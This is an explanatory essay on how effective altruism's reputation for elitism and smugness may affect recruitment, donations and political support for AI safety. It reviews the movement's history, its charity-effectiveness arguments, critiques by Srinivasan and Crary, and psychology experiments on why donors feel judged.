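# How effective altruism's elitist or smug image affects recruitment and donations to AI safety

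## What effective altruism is and how it came to fund AI safety

Effective altruism (EA) is the idea of using evidence and reasoning to do the most good with one's time or money, and the movement based on that idea. It began among philosophers at Oxford in the late 2000s and first focused on global poverty. It has since supplied much of the early money and staff for AI safety, which is research and policy work to prevent serious harm from advanced AI, including loss of human control over it. Critics have called the movement elitist, condescending and cult-like since about 2013. Since September 2026, the Trump administration has attacked EA by name in the dispute over AI regulation.

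Effective altruism's elitist or smug image may have put potential recruits, donors or allies off AI safety, whether or not the image is fair. Judging whether it has requires some background on what effective altruists believe and how they came to spend so much on AI.

### The core claim

In 1972 the Australian philosopher Peter Singer published "Famine, Affluence, and Morality", in which he imagined walking past a shallow pond where a child is drowning. He argued that anyone ought to wade in, because muddy clothes are trivial compared with a death, and that people who can save a life abroad at small cost are in much the same position. In *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it*, Singer (2026) still uses the pond to argue for giving.

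Effective altruists added the claim that the best charities do so much more good per dollar than the worst that choosing the right one matters as much as deciding to give at all. In *The sad decline of effective altruism*, a former supporter recalls this as one of the movement's two founding ideas. The Centre for Effective Altruism, the movement's main support body, puts the gap between some charities at 100 or even 1,000 times in *Effective altruism in depth*.

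The philosopher Toby Ord gives the standard illustration in *The Moral Imperative toward Cost-Effectiveness in Global Health* (2013). A donor with $40,000 to spend on fighting blindness could pay for about one guide dog in the United States, including the dog's training and teaching its owner to work with it. Surgery for trachoma, an infection that turns the eyelids inward until the lashes scrape the eye, costs less than $20 per patient cured. The same money could therefore pay for more than 2,000 cures, so a donor who chooses the guide dog gives up 99.95% of the good the money could have done.

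Ord also had broader evidence from a 2006 compendium of 108 health interventions in poor countries. Health economists compare different kinds of treatment using disability-adjusted life-years (DALYs), which are the years of life a condition takes away plus the years a person lives with it multiplied by a weight for its severity. Dying five years early after ten years of deafness comes to 5 + (10 × 0.333), or 8.33 DALYs. The interventions ranged from 0.02 to 300 DALYs averted per $1,000, with a median of 5. Moving money from the least effective intervention to the most effective multiplies the benefit by 15,000, and moving it from the median multiplies it by 60. Ord granted that errors in the estimates might exaggerate the spread. If the best intervention were ten times worse than estimated and the worst ten times better, the best would still be 150 times as effective as the worst.

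The idea that "choosing matters as much as giving" comes from differences in how many lives programmes save with the same money. If one programme saves 1,000 lives for a given sum and another saves 10,000, moving the sum from the first to the second saves 9,000 more lives, almost as many as the 10,000 saved by a new gift of the same size to the second.

### What is wrong with the guide-dog figures

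*Fact checking comparison between trachoma surgeries and guide dogs* (2017), by a member of the movement, pointed out that surgery can prevent blindness from trachoma but cannot reverse it. Singer, who had repeated the comparison in a 2013 TED talk, replied that he should have said "preventing". In the same thread, Ord's wife, an infectious disease doctor, explained that the figure of under $20 came from doubling the $7.14 cost per eye and dividing by a 77% success rate, which gives about $18.50. The 77% is how often surgery corrects the eyelid, not how often it prevents blindness. Some patients would not have gone blind even without surgery, and in others the condition comes back.

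The charity evaluator GiveWell had raised this problem four years before Ord's essay. Its *Surgeries performed vs. cases of blindness prevented* (2009) took a cost of $20 to $60 per surgery, assumed that half of patients relapse, and tried different guesses for how many would otherwise go blind. The table applies those guesses to the comparison with the dog.

| Assumption | Cost per case of blindness prevented | Cases per $40,000 | Good lost by choosing the dog |
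|---|---|---|---|
| Every successful surgery saves someone's sight (Ord's figure) | under $20 | over 2,000 | 99.95% |
| Half relapse, half would have gone blind | $80–240 | 167–500 | 99.4–99.8% |
| Half relapse, 10–30% would have gone blind | $120–1,200 | 33–333 | 97–99.7% |
| Half relapse, 5% would have gone blind | $800–2,400 | 17–50 | 94–98% |

Ord's wife thought GiveWell's more pessimistic guesses were too low for patients at the surgical stage, and she was comfortable with about $100 per case, or 400 to 1. Singer said his point would be just as strong at 400, or even 40. He is right about the arithmetic, since the last column hardly changes while the ratio falls by a factor of a hundred. But the headline number was still wrong, probably by a factor of five or more, and it had spread through a movement that asks people to trust it because of its numbers. The organiser of one university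 EA club wrote in the thread that when members learned how uncertain such estimates are, they felt they had seen something like false advertising.

In *Revisiting Guide Dogs and Blindness Prevention*, Jeff Kaufman (jefftk, 2023) traced the comparison between guide dogs and sight-saving surgery to a web page from 2011 or earlier. He said effective altruists had mostly stopped using it because nobody had a high-quality evaluation of a charity that does the surgery. He preferred examples a donor can act on, such as malaria nets at around $5,000 per life saved. In the 2017 thread, Ben Todd of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours compared a similar figure with the $1 million or more that rich governments will often spend to save one citizen. He thought a roughly 100-fold difference was defensible, or perhaps 30-fold after allowing for knock-on effects.

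Several members worried instead that the example put people off, and one had stopped using it in introductory talks for that reason. Others warned that it sounded ableist, particularly in Germany, where disability-rights advocates had protested against Singer. Singer said he would keep using his argument unless someone could tell him what was wrong with it. Another member said the example had helped draw them in. These are anecdotes from a few insiders, and they conflict. 34th Street Magazine's *Saving Everyone, Everywhere, Across Space and Time*, a student report from the University of Pennsylvania, describes the president of the campus EA club still pitching newcomers with the $40,000 dog and the $20 surgery in 2026.

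### The founding organisations

Ord and his fellow Oxford philosopher William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can in 2009. Its members pledge at least 10% of their income to the most effective charities (Beatrice Nolan and Forlini, 2026, *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*). GiveWell, founded by Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, researches which charities are most effective. By its own count, it has directed $1.4 billion to programmes that it expects to save over 340,000 lives.

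80,000 Hours followed in 2011 and is named after the number of hours in a working life. Unlike the other two, which direct money, it looks for the careers that do the most good and steers people toward them. Quillette's *How Effective Altruism Lost Its Way* retells how the Centre for Effective Altruism got its name. In October 2011, MacAskill complained to colleagues that "do-gooder", the current word for people like them, "sucks". They voted for the Centre's name after two months of brainstorming and polls. The Centre now runs conferences and an online forum and supports hundreds of student and city groups.

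The largest funder, Open Philanthropy, grew out of GiveWell. Karnofsky co-founded it, and it mainly gives away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

### From bed nets to AI

Nobody in the movement had to abandon the founding logic to arrive at AI. The route runs roughly like this:

1. A life counts equally wherever the person lives. This is Singer's pond, and it sends money from rich countries to poor ones.
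2. A life counts equally whenever the person lives. Future people could vastly outnumber everyone alive today, so protecting the long-run future becomes a key moral priority. That view is longtermism.
3. Extinction would prevent all of those future lives, so even a small cut in its probability has a very large expected value (the size of the benefit multiplied by the chance of getting it).
4. Effective altruists look for problems that are important, neglected and tractable. Many of them came to think that advanced AI was the most serious extinction risk and that very few people were working on it.
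5. A funder who cares about expected value should accept many failures in exchange for a rare, huge success. In a 2016 essay Karnofsky called this "hits-based" giving and said Open Philanthropy would back work with a more than 90% chance of failing.

A hypothetical example shows why expected-value arithmetic can favor AI safety. At $5,000 per life, $1 million of malaria nets saves 200 people. Suppose the same $1 million lowered the chance of human extinction by one in a million. With eight billion people alive, that would save 8,000 lives in expectation, forty times as many. The gift would match the nets even if it lowered the chance by only one in 40 million. This calculation counts only people alive today, so a donor can reject longtermism and still fund AI safety, provided the danger is near and the money helps.

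The weakest step in the argument is that nobody can measure a change of one in 40 million. Researchers can count malaria deaths with and without nets, but no trial can count avoided extinctions. Quillette's essay emphasizes this problem, contrasting the movement's insistence on hard evidence in global health with its tolerance for conjecture about AI. Brian Berkey, an ethicist at Pennsylvania's Wharton School who has backed the movement since its early days, disagrees with an earlier step. He told 34th Street Magazine that there are strong arguments for improving existing lives over creating new ones.

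Open Philanthropy applied this reasoning in March 2017, when it recommended a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a non-profit research laboratory. Benjamin Ross Hoffman's *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (2017) counts this as more than all the funder's other AI safety grants combined. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) says the funder expected the main benefit to come from influence, since Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and help oversee its safety and governance work. It also thought that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably matter far more than groups that only study risk. The grant's terms would not get a bed-net charity through GiveWell's review: the staff were willing to spend a lot "for a relatively small chance of very large impact", and they planned informal yearly reviews, with questions such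 as whether the partnership had changed anything OpenAI did.

The page also disclosed that two of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, worked at OpenAI and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The Amodeis later helped found the AI company Anthropic. According to *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026), neither has identified as an effective altruist, though the company's early staff and funders had deep ties to the movement.

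A large share of effective altruism's money now goes to AI, but how large depends on which funders and years one counts. Jacob Davis, in Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026), puts Coefficient Giving's 2025 grants at roughly $840 million. Nearly $490 million went to long-term and existential risks, overwhelmingly AI safety, and about $150 million to global health and development. In an AFP story that ran as eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, says that global health has for many years received much more than AI. Both may be right, because Davis counts one funder in one year, while Robinson seems to mean the whole movement over many years, including what ordinary donors give through GiveWell.

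Davis also argues that AI safety now fails the movement's own test of whether a cause is tractable and neglected. He says that nobody has a technical road map to safe AI, and that the field hardly looks neglected when Anthropic has gone public at around $1.5 trillion. The valuation is a poor measure of neglect, because investors are paying for a business that sells AI and only part of its spending goes to safety. His point about tractability is harder to answer.

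### Four complaints and three outcomes

Critics tend to run several charges together, though quite different evidence bears on each.

Calling effective altruism "elitist" is a complaint about who belongs to it, which surveys can largely settle. The movement's own 2024 survey, which Nolan and Forlini cite, found that members were 68.8% male, 75% white, 32 years old on average, and highly educated. MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism* (2022) described longtermism in particular as popular among "an elite slice" of people in technology and politics.

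"Smug" describes how members speak, or how listeners hear them. In *Getting Good*, Harry Levov (2026) remembers hearing Robinson tell the story of the pond at a college near the farm where Levov worked. He found the simplicity of the scheme "especially insulting", and he and his friends criticised it as they walked through the garden. Yet he describes Robinson as a slight, friendly man who looked cautiously at a small crowd. Some of the offence may therefore come from the message that comfortable people are neglecting a duty, and a gentler speaker would not remove it.

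The technocratic complaint is that a few analysts with spreadsheets decide what other people need, leaving politics out. The philosopher Alice Crary, in *Against ‘Effective Altruism’* (2021), notes that critics on the left associate the movement's moral theory with a tendency to depoliticise. Whether a movement is technocratic in this sense does not depend on its members' jobs or education.

"Cult-like" describes how the group treats its members and responds to doubt. Émile Torres (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, calls it "a dangerous cult". Crystal Lin, who co-ran the EA club at the University of Toronto, makes a milder criticism: she found that her mentors at the Centre tended to proselytise. She told 34th Street Magazine that she quit because she disliked how "instrumental" she felt.

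Any of these could affect AI safety through recruitment, donations or political support. Recruitment covers who joins the movement's groups and who takes up work on AI safety, and donations cover who gives to AI safety and how much. Political support means whether voters, legislators and officials will back AI safety policies and the organisations that promote them.

The three don't have to go together. Lin liked the ideas but left anyway. Levov tried to forget the pond, but it kept bothering him, and in October 2025 he was at the movement's conference in New York, writing about it. One couple supplies most of the largest funder's budget, so their opinion of effective altruism can matter more to donations than that of a million strangers, although those strangers still have influence as voters.

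## The first charges of elitism and moral superiority, 2013 to 2021

In 2013 Ken Berger, head of the American charity evaluator Charity Navigator, and Robert Penna, a consultant to it, published *The Elitist Philanthropy of So-Called Effective Altruism* in Stanford Social Innovation Review. They called effective altruism "defective altruism" and accused its supporters of claiming the moral high ground without justification.

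Berger and Penna accepted the use of evidence, and wanted donors to look past slogans and find the organisations doing the best work in their chosen field. They objected to comparing the fields with one another, as Singer did with the guide dog and the eye surgery. They also cited a book in which Eric Friedman, a GiveWell supporter, compared a patient at St. Jude, an American children's hospital, with one at a provincial hospital in Angola and asked why the first was so much more worthy of life. Berger and Penna thought this wrongly accused St. Jude's donors of callousness. They called the approach "charitable imperialism", by which they meant treating one's own cause as just and other people's as more or less a waste.

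William MacAskill replied in the same journal with *What Charity Navigator Gets Wrong About Effective Altruism*. He imagined a burning building with a family of five inside and a $20,000 painting in the garage next door. Someone who saved the painting instead of the family because he was passionate about the arts would have done wrong. MacAskill asked how that man differs from a donor who gives $20,000 to a gallery when the same money would save several strangers. He had also emailed Berger and Penna to check his understanding of their view that nobody can weigh one person's interests against another's, and they agreed that he had it about right. This view does not hold up as a general principle, because triage nurses weigh interests every day and anyone who held it consistently would have no reason to prefer the family to the painting.

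Penna made a better argument in the comments under the original article. He wrote that freedom of conscience includes the choice of charity, and that it is nobody's role to tell another person his cause is not worthy. MacAskill answered that we leave people alone about things like whom they sleep with because nobody else's interests are at stake, whereas a lifetime of donations determines whether tens or hundreds of people live. This shows that a donor's choice is open to criticism, but not that criticising it is kind or will change where anyone donates.

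Berger and Penna also asked what would happen to the arts, local charities and medical research if everyone followed GiveWell's advice. Effective altruists answer that the advice is about where to give the next dollar. Once malaria net programs have all the money they can use, the next dollar does more good elsewhere.

Their forecast that giving would become centralised, with experts deciding where the money goes, has held up better. GiveWell (2026) directed $427 million to charitable programmes in 2025. In November 2026, Reid (2026) announced in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028* that Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, would put $4.5 billion into GiveWell's recommendations from 2026 through 2028. That averages $1.5 billion a year, about three and a half times everything GiveWell directed in 2025, and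 it comes from one couple on the advice of one research group. Charity as a whole has not become centralised, since Americans give hundreds of billions of dollars a year, mostly where they like. Charity Navigator has moved a little towards its old opponents by publishing its own guide, *Cost-Effective Organizations Saving Lives Globally*. The guide offers a list to donors who want one, but doesn't tell other donors that they chose badly.

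### A librarian's million dollars

Carol Sue Snowden worked for 30 years at the Whitehall branch of the public library in Columbus, Ohio, where she led story time. She drove a used Chevrolet and spent little on anything but books. She died of ovarian cancer in 2008, aged 57. According to HuffPost, she left $530,000 to her branch and $70,000 to each of seven local schools, a total of $1,020,000. Her colleagues gasped when they learned of the bequest. The Columbus Metropolitan Library says her last wish was to inspire a love of reading in children, and her money helped build a space for children and teenagers.

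Her case later entered the academic debate about effective altruism, because MacAskill's argument about the gallery seems to apply to her too. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* puts the average cost of saving a life at $3,500 to $5,500, depending on the programme, which gives a way to estimate what her money could have done there.

| Programme | Cost per life saved | Lives for the library's $530,000 | Lives for one school's $70,000 | Lives for the whole gift |
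|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vitamin A supplements | $3,500 | 151 | 20 | 291 |
| Malaria medicine | $4,000 | 133 | 18 | 255 |
| Cash incentives for vaccination | $4,500 | 118 | 16 | 227 |
| Malaria nets | $5,500 | 96 | 13 | 185 |

The costs are rough estimates based on grants made in 2022 to 2024, and the table ignores inflation since 2008. In its guide to its methods, GiveWell (2017) warns that its estimates depend on informed guesses and on value judgements that donors may reject, such as how to weigh a rise in income against preventing a death. In 2011 its staff found that one estimate in the 2006 compendium Ord had relied on was wrong by a factor of about 100. But even if today's figures are ten times too optimistic, Snowden's money would still have saved about 19 to 29 people, so doubts about the numbers are not enough to defend her choice.

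The reasoning that ends in a judgement on her has four steps:

1. The money could have saved somewhere around 185 to 291 lives.
2. Saving them would have been a better result than a children's room and some help for seven schools.
3. Snowden should therefore have given the money to save them.
4. Snowden was therefore less good, or less admirable, than a donor who pays for nets.

GiveWell's research supports only the first step, though most people would accept the second. The third depends on a further premise, that a donor must give a stranger's child exactly as much weight as the children she reads to. The fourth doesn't follow from the first three. Few effective altruists would say it aloud, but listeners can easily think the first three imply it.

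Singling out Snowden is also odd. HuffPost reports that she asked her three sisters before leaving her savings to the community rather than to them. If she had left everything to her sisters, the same lives would have gone unsaved and nobody would have counted them. If the argument's third step is right, nearly every inheritance in a rich country is wrong, yet the example is a woman who gave her savings away.

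### What members said among themselves

Members of the movement had noticed the slide from the third step to the fourth. In 2015 one of them listed on its forum the complaints he had heard from outsiders: effective altruists were smug, they were cold-hearted, they gave the rich a way to feel moral, and only privileged people could join. He thought the last two were fair. He blamed the smugness mainly on confusing doing good with being good. In his example, Clare earns £30,000 and gives away half of it, while Flo earns £300,000 and gives away £30,000. Flo does twice as much good, but Clare, like Snowden, has given up far more, and she remains more virtuous than Flo even if she picks a weaker charity by mistake.

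He recommended that members discuss which actions are better and avoid discussing which people are. He also said they should stop praising their own views as "rational", which amounts to calling them correct, and that the 10% pledge should ask less of people on low incomes. He admitted that when he spoke to wealthy people, he sometimes pretended to think that giving 10% would make them moral heroes. A movement that judges by results has a reason to flatter big donors, and he recognized that this conflicted with his own advice.

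One commenter doubted that anyone could separate doing good from being good. This person was happy for the movement to stay a gathering of "smart, wealthy, influential critical thinkers", but worried that calling oneself an effective altruist was a holier-than-thou claim, and suggested "neglected causes movement" instead. Current Affairs' *Defective Altruism* (2022) makes the same objection to the name, and its title repeats a pun that Berger and Penna had used. Someone from 80,000 Hours regretted that its focus on talented graduates made the movement look more elitist, but saw no easy way to avoid this. Another member proposed building a new political movement for foreign aid. After a reader asked why they would not simply help existing campaigns, and said the proposal gave off the same smugness the post warned about, the member rewrote it.

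The complaints on the list came from conversations, so we can't tell from the list how common any of them was. But it does show that the movement knew about its reputation years before scandals and political attacks made it famous.

### Srinivasan on friends, power and robots

The philosopher Amia Srinivasan attacked the third step directly in *Stop the Robot Apocalypse* (2015), her London Review of Books review of MacAskill's book *Doing Good Better*. A politer tone would not have answered her objection. She was not against giving, and halfway through the book she set up a regular donation to one of the charities he endorses.

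MacAskill describes visiting a hospital in Addis Ababa for women with fistula, a childbirth injury. The women hugged him and thanked him for coming. He later decided against giving to the foundation that supports the hospital, because he could help more people elsewhere. He reasoned that it was arbitrary that he had seen this problem up close and not some other. Srinivasan agrees, but points out that our ties to family and friends are arbitrary too. A tie that begins by chance can still become a reason to act. You stay with a bereaved friend because she is your friend, not because you have already done enough good for others that month.

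On this view, thirty years of story time gave Snowden a reason of her own to help the children of Whitehall, but it is hard to say how strong that reason is. Almost everyone thinks a mother may save her own child before two strangers, while far fewer would say that a reading room may come before 185 strangers. Donors have to decide where between the two the line falls, and Srinivasan offers them no way to tell. She would probably refuse to draw a line, since she doubts that ethics can be done from a wholly impersonal standpoint.

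Srinivasan's second complaint was about politics. MacAskill's book uses the word "oppression" once, she noted, and does not address the deep causes of poverty, among them debt, war and the exploitation of labour. She wrote that effective altruism studies power only "to better align itself with it", but conceded that nothing in its principles requires this. If a revolution would do the most good, effective altruists ought to back one. In practice, though, their method is hard to apply to revolutions. When MacAskill advised an Oxford student on whether to go into electoral politics, he started from historical odds of one in thirty that someone like her would reach Parliament, estimated the resources an MP controls, and valued her attempt at £8 million. Nobody can do the same calculation for a revolution, because nobody knows the odds or what would come after. The further effective altruists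 go into politics, Srinivasan argued, the more they must rely on ordinary judgement and the less their method adds.

Her third target, which gave the review its title, was the movement's concern with human extinction, above all from AI. She had read that the subject dominated much of the movement's 2015 conference at Google's headquarters. The case for caring rested on the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate that as many as 10⁵² future lives are at stake. If there is only a 1% chance that he is right, and a project cuts the risk of extinction by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point (10⁻²⁰), the expected gain is 10⁵² × 10⁻² × 10⁻²⁰, or 10³⁰ lives. With inputs like these, almost any project would seem worthwhile. Srinivasan described the result as a hundred billion times the value of saving a billion people, but that is 10²⁰ lives, which is too low by a factor of ten billion.

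She suspected that the conclusion was flattering to the people who reached it: "Who doesn't want to believe that their work is of overwhelming humanitarian significance?" Computer scientists therefore have good reason to double-check their reasoning, but the conclusion's appeal to them has no bearing on whether AI is dangerous.

The movement took Srinivasan's review well. On its forum, *Thread for discussing critical review of Doing Good Better* called it among the most thoughtful outside criticism in some time and said she had talked at length with MacAskill before publishing it.

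### Crary's charge of moral corruption

Six years later, Alice Crary was much less friendly. In *Against ‘Effective Altruism’*, she grants that many members are sincere but calls the movement as a whole "a straightforward example of moral corruption".

Part of Crary's case extends Srinivasan's point about politics. Effective altruists prefer what they can measure, and a single short-term intervention is far easier to measure than a campaign to change an institution. Her example is Animal Charity Evaluators, which rates animal charities by effective altruist principles. Of the nine groups that received its two highest ratings in 2019, at least eight dealt with farmed animals, and six of those eight mainly wanted better conditions inside industrial farming. Groups that work through churches and local markets in Black and Brown neighbourhoods, or that campaign against the spread of factory farms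 in poorer countries, have a harder time producing numbers. Crary describes the raters as king-makers whose verdicts move money between organisations, and she reports that advocates keep their objections quiet for fear of losing funders.

Defenders, including Brian Berkey, reply that this is an argument for doing effective altruism better. If campaigns against institutions do more good, effective altruists should fund them and find ways to assess them. Crary accepts the reply up to a point. She also admits that better conditions spare animals real pain and might hasten the end of factory farming, though they might equally prolong it. Nobody knows which, so the example isn't enough to support her verdict.

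Her deeper objection is to the phrase "the most good". Drawing on Philippa Foot and other women who taught philosophy at Oxford in the mid-twentieth century, she holds that acting rightly means responding well to the situation one is in. Sometimes that calls for helping people and sometimes for giving them what they are owed, and no external scale can measure both. This is an objection to the view that all of morality can be added up into a single total. It is weaker against a donor who has already decided to spend $10,000 helping strangers and wants to know whether the money will reach two of them or two hundred. *Effective Altruism and Its Critics* distinguishes a thin version of the doctrine, which asks people to use a substantial share of their spare resources to do the most good they can, from a thick version that defines good largely as welfare and judges acts by their consequences.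 Crary's argument is strong against the thick version, but Berger and Penna were attacking the thin one, and they lost that argument.

She also condemns "earning to give", the practice of taking a highly paid job in order to donate more, because it draws on wealth whose origins the movement never questions. Srinivasan recounts that MacAskill used to defend bankers who gave to charity by arguing that someone else would do the job, and the harm, anyway. By 2015 he and his colleagues had already conceded that this was less certain than they had thought, and he no longer recommended the parts of banking that he believed caused direct harm.

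Crary's complaint about measurement fits AI safety badly. Open Philanthropy made its 2017 grant to OpenAI to gain influence and planned only informal reviews of the results, which is nearly the opposite of the fault she found in the animal charities. Her point about king-makers fits much better, because AI safety also depends on a handful of funders whom its researchers can't easily risk offending. In *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, Crary (2023) turned to that side of the movement and treated it as an outgrowth of the same philosophy.

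### An old hostility and a new one

People who give money away have long attracted suspicion. Beth Breeze (2025), in *Critiquing the Critics*, starts with the Venerable Bede, who objected in the eighth century to giving the poor wealth gained by exploiting people. In 1545 Henry Brinklow mocked the rich for helping the blind and lame only on Sundays. When Andrew Carnegie and John D. Rockefeller set up their foundations in the early twentieth century, Frank Walsh called the foundations a menace to the nation's welfare. The villain of a 2011 Muppets film is an oil baron whom Kermit introduces as a "wealthy philanthropist".

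Breeze, who studies philanthropy at the University of Kent, openly sides with donors and sorts the attacks on them into three kinds. Academics say that big giving entrenches unequal power, charity insiders say that donors choose the wrong causes, and populists attack donors' motives and characters. She thinks the attacks are effective partly because some are true, partly because hardly anyone answers them, and partly because a generous person can make others feel judged, an effect psychologists have tested in experiments. She also notes that large gifts start arguments about capitalism while superyachts do not. She thinks scholars have been competing to be the most severe. Writing on effective altruism has grown harsher in a similar way, up to Leif Wenar's 2024 essay "The Deaths of Effective Altruism", which Schliesser (2024), in *On Shallow Ponds and Effective Altruism*, called one of two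 "mighty takedowns" of the movement.

Srinivasan and Crary are academic critics in Breeze's classification, and their concerns about wealth and power would apply to Rockefeller as well as to Moskovitz. The common charge that donors give to look good fits effective altruism's founders poorly. As graduate students, MacAskill promised to give away everything he earned above £20,000 and Ord everything above £18,000.

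Effective altruism is unusual in that it began as an attack on other givers. Its supporters told donors that they had picked the wrong cause, which Breeze calls the insider critique, and built a movement around that criticism, with a name and a pledge. Carnegie built libraries but did not object to people of modest means giving to them too. Effective altruists therefore draw both the old resentment of rich donors and the resentment of ordinary donors who are told that their own gifts fell short.

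Breeze believes that constant criticism discourages large gifts, and she quotes a fundraiser who fears the same. But she says nobody can isolate or quantify the effect. She expects one on the general grounds that people give partly to be well thought of and do less of what earns them scorn.

### What a better tone would change

Some of the early offence was avoidable. Berger and Penna objected to Singer's reference to one blind "American", which they took as an attempt to induce guilt, and to Friedman's remark that people who give his way "may be intellectually superior". Effective altruists could drop such phrases, along with "rational" and perhaps the name, without changing where they donate. They could also admire Snowden while hoping that other librarians read GiveWell's website.

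Even if effective altruists spoke more gently, the pledge would still be harder on a cleaner than on a banker, one couple would still decide where billions of dollars go, and Srinivasan's questions about friendship and power would be as hard as before. Another charge concerns both manner and substance. However gently someone explains that a different gift would have saved 200 people, the listener still learns that hers did not, and she may dislike the messenger for it.

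## Why donors can feel judged, according to experiments

A donor who learns that another charity would have saved more lives might come to dislike the person who told her. She may feel accused and hit back, or she may conclude that someone who chooses charities by calculation would make a cold friend. The best evidence for the first reaction comes from psychological research on vegetarians, while studies of charitable giving mostly support the second.

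### The reproach that meat-eaters expect

Psychologists use "do-gooder derogation" to mean disparaging people who act on moral grounds, often for fear of being judged by them. In the first study in *Do-Gooder Derogation*, Minson and Monin (2011) asked 47 students who ate meat for three words they associated with vegetarians, and nearly half gave at least one negative word, such as "preachy" or "self-righteous". The students also rated people's morality on a scale from −3 to 3. They rated vegetarians only 0.32 points above non-vegetarians, but expected vegetarians to put the gap at 2.89 points. The bigger the gap a student expected, the more negative their words tended to be (a correlation of −0.52 between the expected gap and how positive the words were).

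People who already dislike vegetarians may assume that vegetarians are smug, which would produce the same correlation. The second study therefore changed only the order of the questions. Some of the 255 students considered how vegetarians would judge their morality before rating vegetarians on traits such as kindness and conceit, while the others gave their ratings first. Those who considered the judgement first rated vegetarians more harshly, at 3.79 against 3.62 on a seven-point scale. They had learned nothing new about vegetarians, so thinking about being judged must have made the difference.

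The effect is small, about a third of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual ratings spread). By convention, psychologists call 0.2 standard deviations small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The students all came from one university. They still thought vegetarians slightly more moral than other people, and Minson and Monin call their attitude "a puzzling ambivalence" rather than outright hostility.

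They then tested whether the feared reproach was real, using 67 people, 24 of them vegetarians. Meat-eaters expected vegetarians to rate their morality at −1.14, but vegetarians actually rated it at −0.33, so most of the reproach was imaginary. It may be less so for effective altruism, because a vegetarian can eat without commenting on other people's food, whereas Singer uses his pond argument to tell comfortable people outright that they are neglecting a duty.

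When the students gave their views on eating meat at the end, those who had rated vegetarians after thinking about being judged, and so could retaliate in their ratings, were slightly less in favour of it than those who had rated them beforehand (4.92 against 5.15). Minson and Monin suggest that people feel less need to reject a moral argument once they have criticised those who make it. The difference was only marginally significant, but this unexpected result should encourage effective altruists. It also fits the case of Harry Levov, who found the story of the pond insulting but later attended the movement's conference.

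Monin and two colleagues had tested the theory behind this work in 2008 by asking people to pick a burglar from a line-up in which the obvious culprit was the only Black man. Participants who had accused him disliked a peer who refused to choose and called the task offensive, while observers who had accused nobody preferred the one who refused. FORRT's *The rejection of moral rebels*, an entry in a database of repeated experiments, lists two attempts to reproduce the 2008 work, and both failed. Neither attempt tested the vegetarian study, but its small effect comes from one campus and needs its own replication before anyone relies on it much.

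### Givers who gain something

People also judge givers harshly for benefiting from their own good deeds. In *Tainted Altruism*, Newman and Cain (2014) told participants about a man who volunteered for hours each week at a woman's workplace to win her affection. Some read that the workplace was a homeless shelter and others that it was a coffee shop. Participants rated the shelter volunteer's morality 4.75 out of 9 and the coffee-shop volunteer's 5.62, though only the shelter volunteer had helped anyone in need. A third group read both stories, rated the two men about equally moral and recognised that the shelter work did more good.

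Another of their experiments suggests why. A shop owner who gave millions to charity for the publicity got lower ratings than one who spent the same amount on advertising. The order reversed when participants read a reminder that the first owner could have bought advertising and the second could have given to charity. Without the reminder, people seem to compare a self-interested giver with a generous one, but not to compare a self-interested advertiser with anyone.

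This effect has replicated well. Alcala, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *The tainted altruism effect*, repeated the shop-owner experiment with 501 Americans chosen to resemble the population by age, sex and ethnicity. They preregistered the study, fixing their hypotheses and analysis before collecting data, and found a large effect (d = 0.84). Hafenbrädl (2026), in *Social Rewards Protection Theory*, repeated the lovestruck-volunteer experiment with 798 people and found a smaller one (d = 0.39). The gap between the shelter and the coffee shop disappeared (5.07 against 5.09) in a version where the man tells the woman at his interview that he has come only because he wants to date her. Hafenbrädl argues that people reserve praise for kindness that requires some sacrifice, and resent anyone who seems to claim the praise without making the sacrifice.

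Being open about motives may matter more generally. *How Donor Motives Shape Third-Party Perceptions* describes seven studies from 2026 in which 1,690 people judged donors who made identical gifts, motivated by either justice or generosity. People's opinions of the donors depended on whether the donors stated their own motives.

None of this explains why people would dislike a donor who pays for malaria nets, since she gains nothing from them. It would apply better to someone who funds AI safety while holding shares in an AI company. If Hafenbrädl's result carries over, that donor would benefit from disclosing the shares before a critic does.

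The money at stake can be large. Newman and Cain describe Dan Pallotta, whose company raised more than $305 million for charities over nine years. The company collapsed after the public learned that he earned nearly $400,000 a year. By his account, donations from one annual event fell from $71 million to $11 million. Some of that fall must come from losing the organiser, so the case can't show how much the scandal alone reduced donations.

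### Charity as a matter of taste

Robert Penna told MacAskill that nobody may call another person's cause unworthy, and most people seem to agree with him. In *Impediments to Effective Altruism*, Berman, Barasch and colleagues (2018) asked 126 people how much personal taste, rather than objective measures, should guide various decisions. Charity scored 4.85 on a seven-point scale, about the same as choosing a restaurant (4.74) and well above investments (3.74) and medical treatments (3.42). Only art scored higher, at 5.68.

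In their next study, 404 people read about Mary, who was choosing between two charities. For $100, one would feed five children in Africa for a month and the other would give a homeless person in her town two hours of job training. Participants answered on a scale from 1 (definitely the local charity) to 7 (definitely the African one).

When Mary felt a connection to poor countries, participants told her to feed the children (5.26) and also thought that this did the most good (5.59). When she felt a connection to her own town, they told her to pay for the training (3.00), but still leaned towards thinking that the African charity did the most good (4.55). The gap between these last two ratings is fairly large (d = 0.72). Participants thought Mary was entitled to choose the less effective charity because she cared about it more.

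Mary's feelings also seem to have influenced the answers about effectiveness. The charities and prices were the same in both versions, but the rating for which charity did the most good fell by one point when she preferred the local one. Some participants may have been reluctant to say that her favourite did less good, even when the question was only about results.

People apply a stricter standard to professionals. Berman and colleagues found that participants relied much more on outcome figures when they allocated aid on behalf of an organisation than when they gave their own money. Grantmakers at GiveWell or Coefficient Giving can therefore probably compare causes without offending many people. They are more likely to cause offence when they present the comparison to a private donor who sees her choice of charity as a matter of personal taste.

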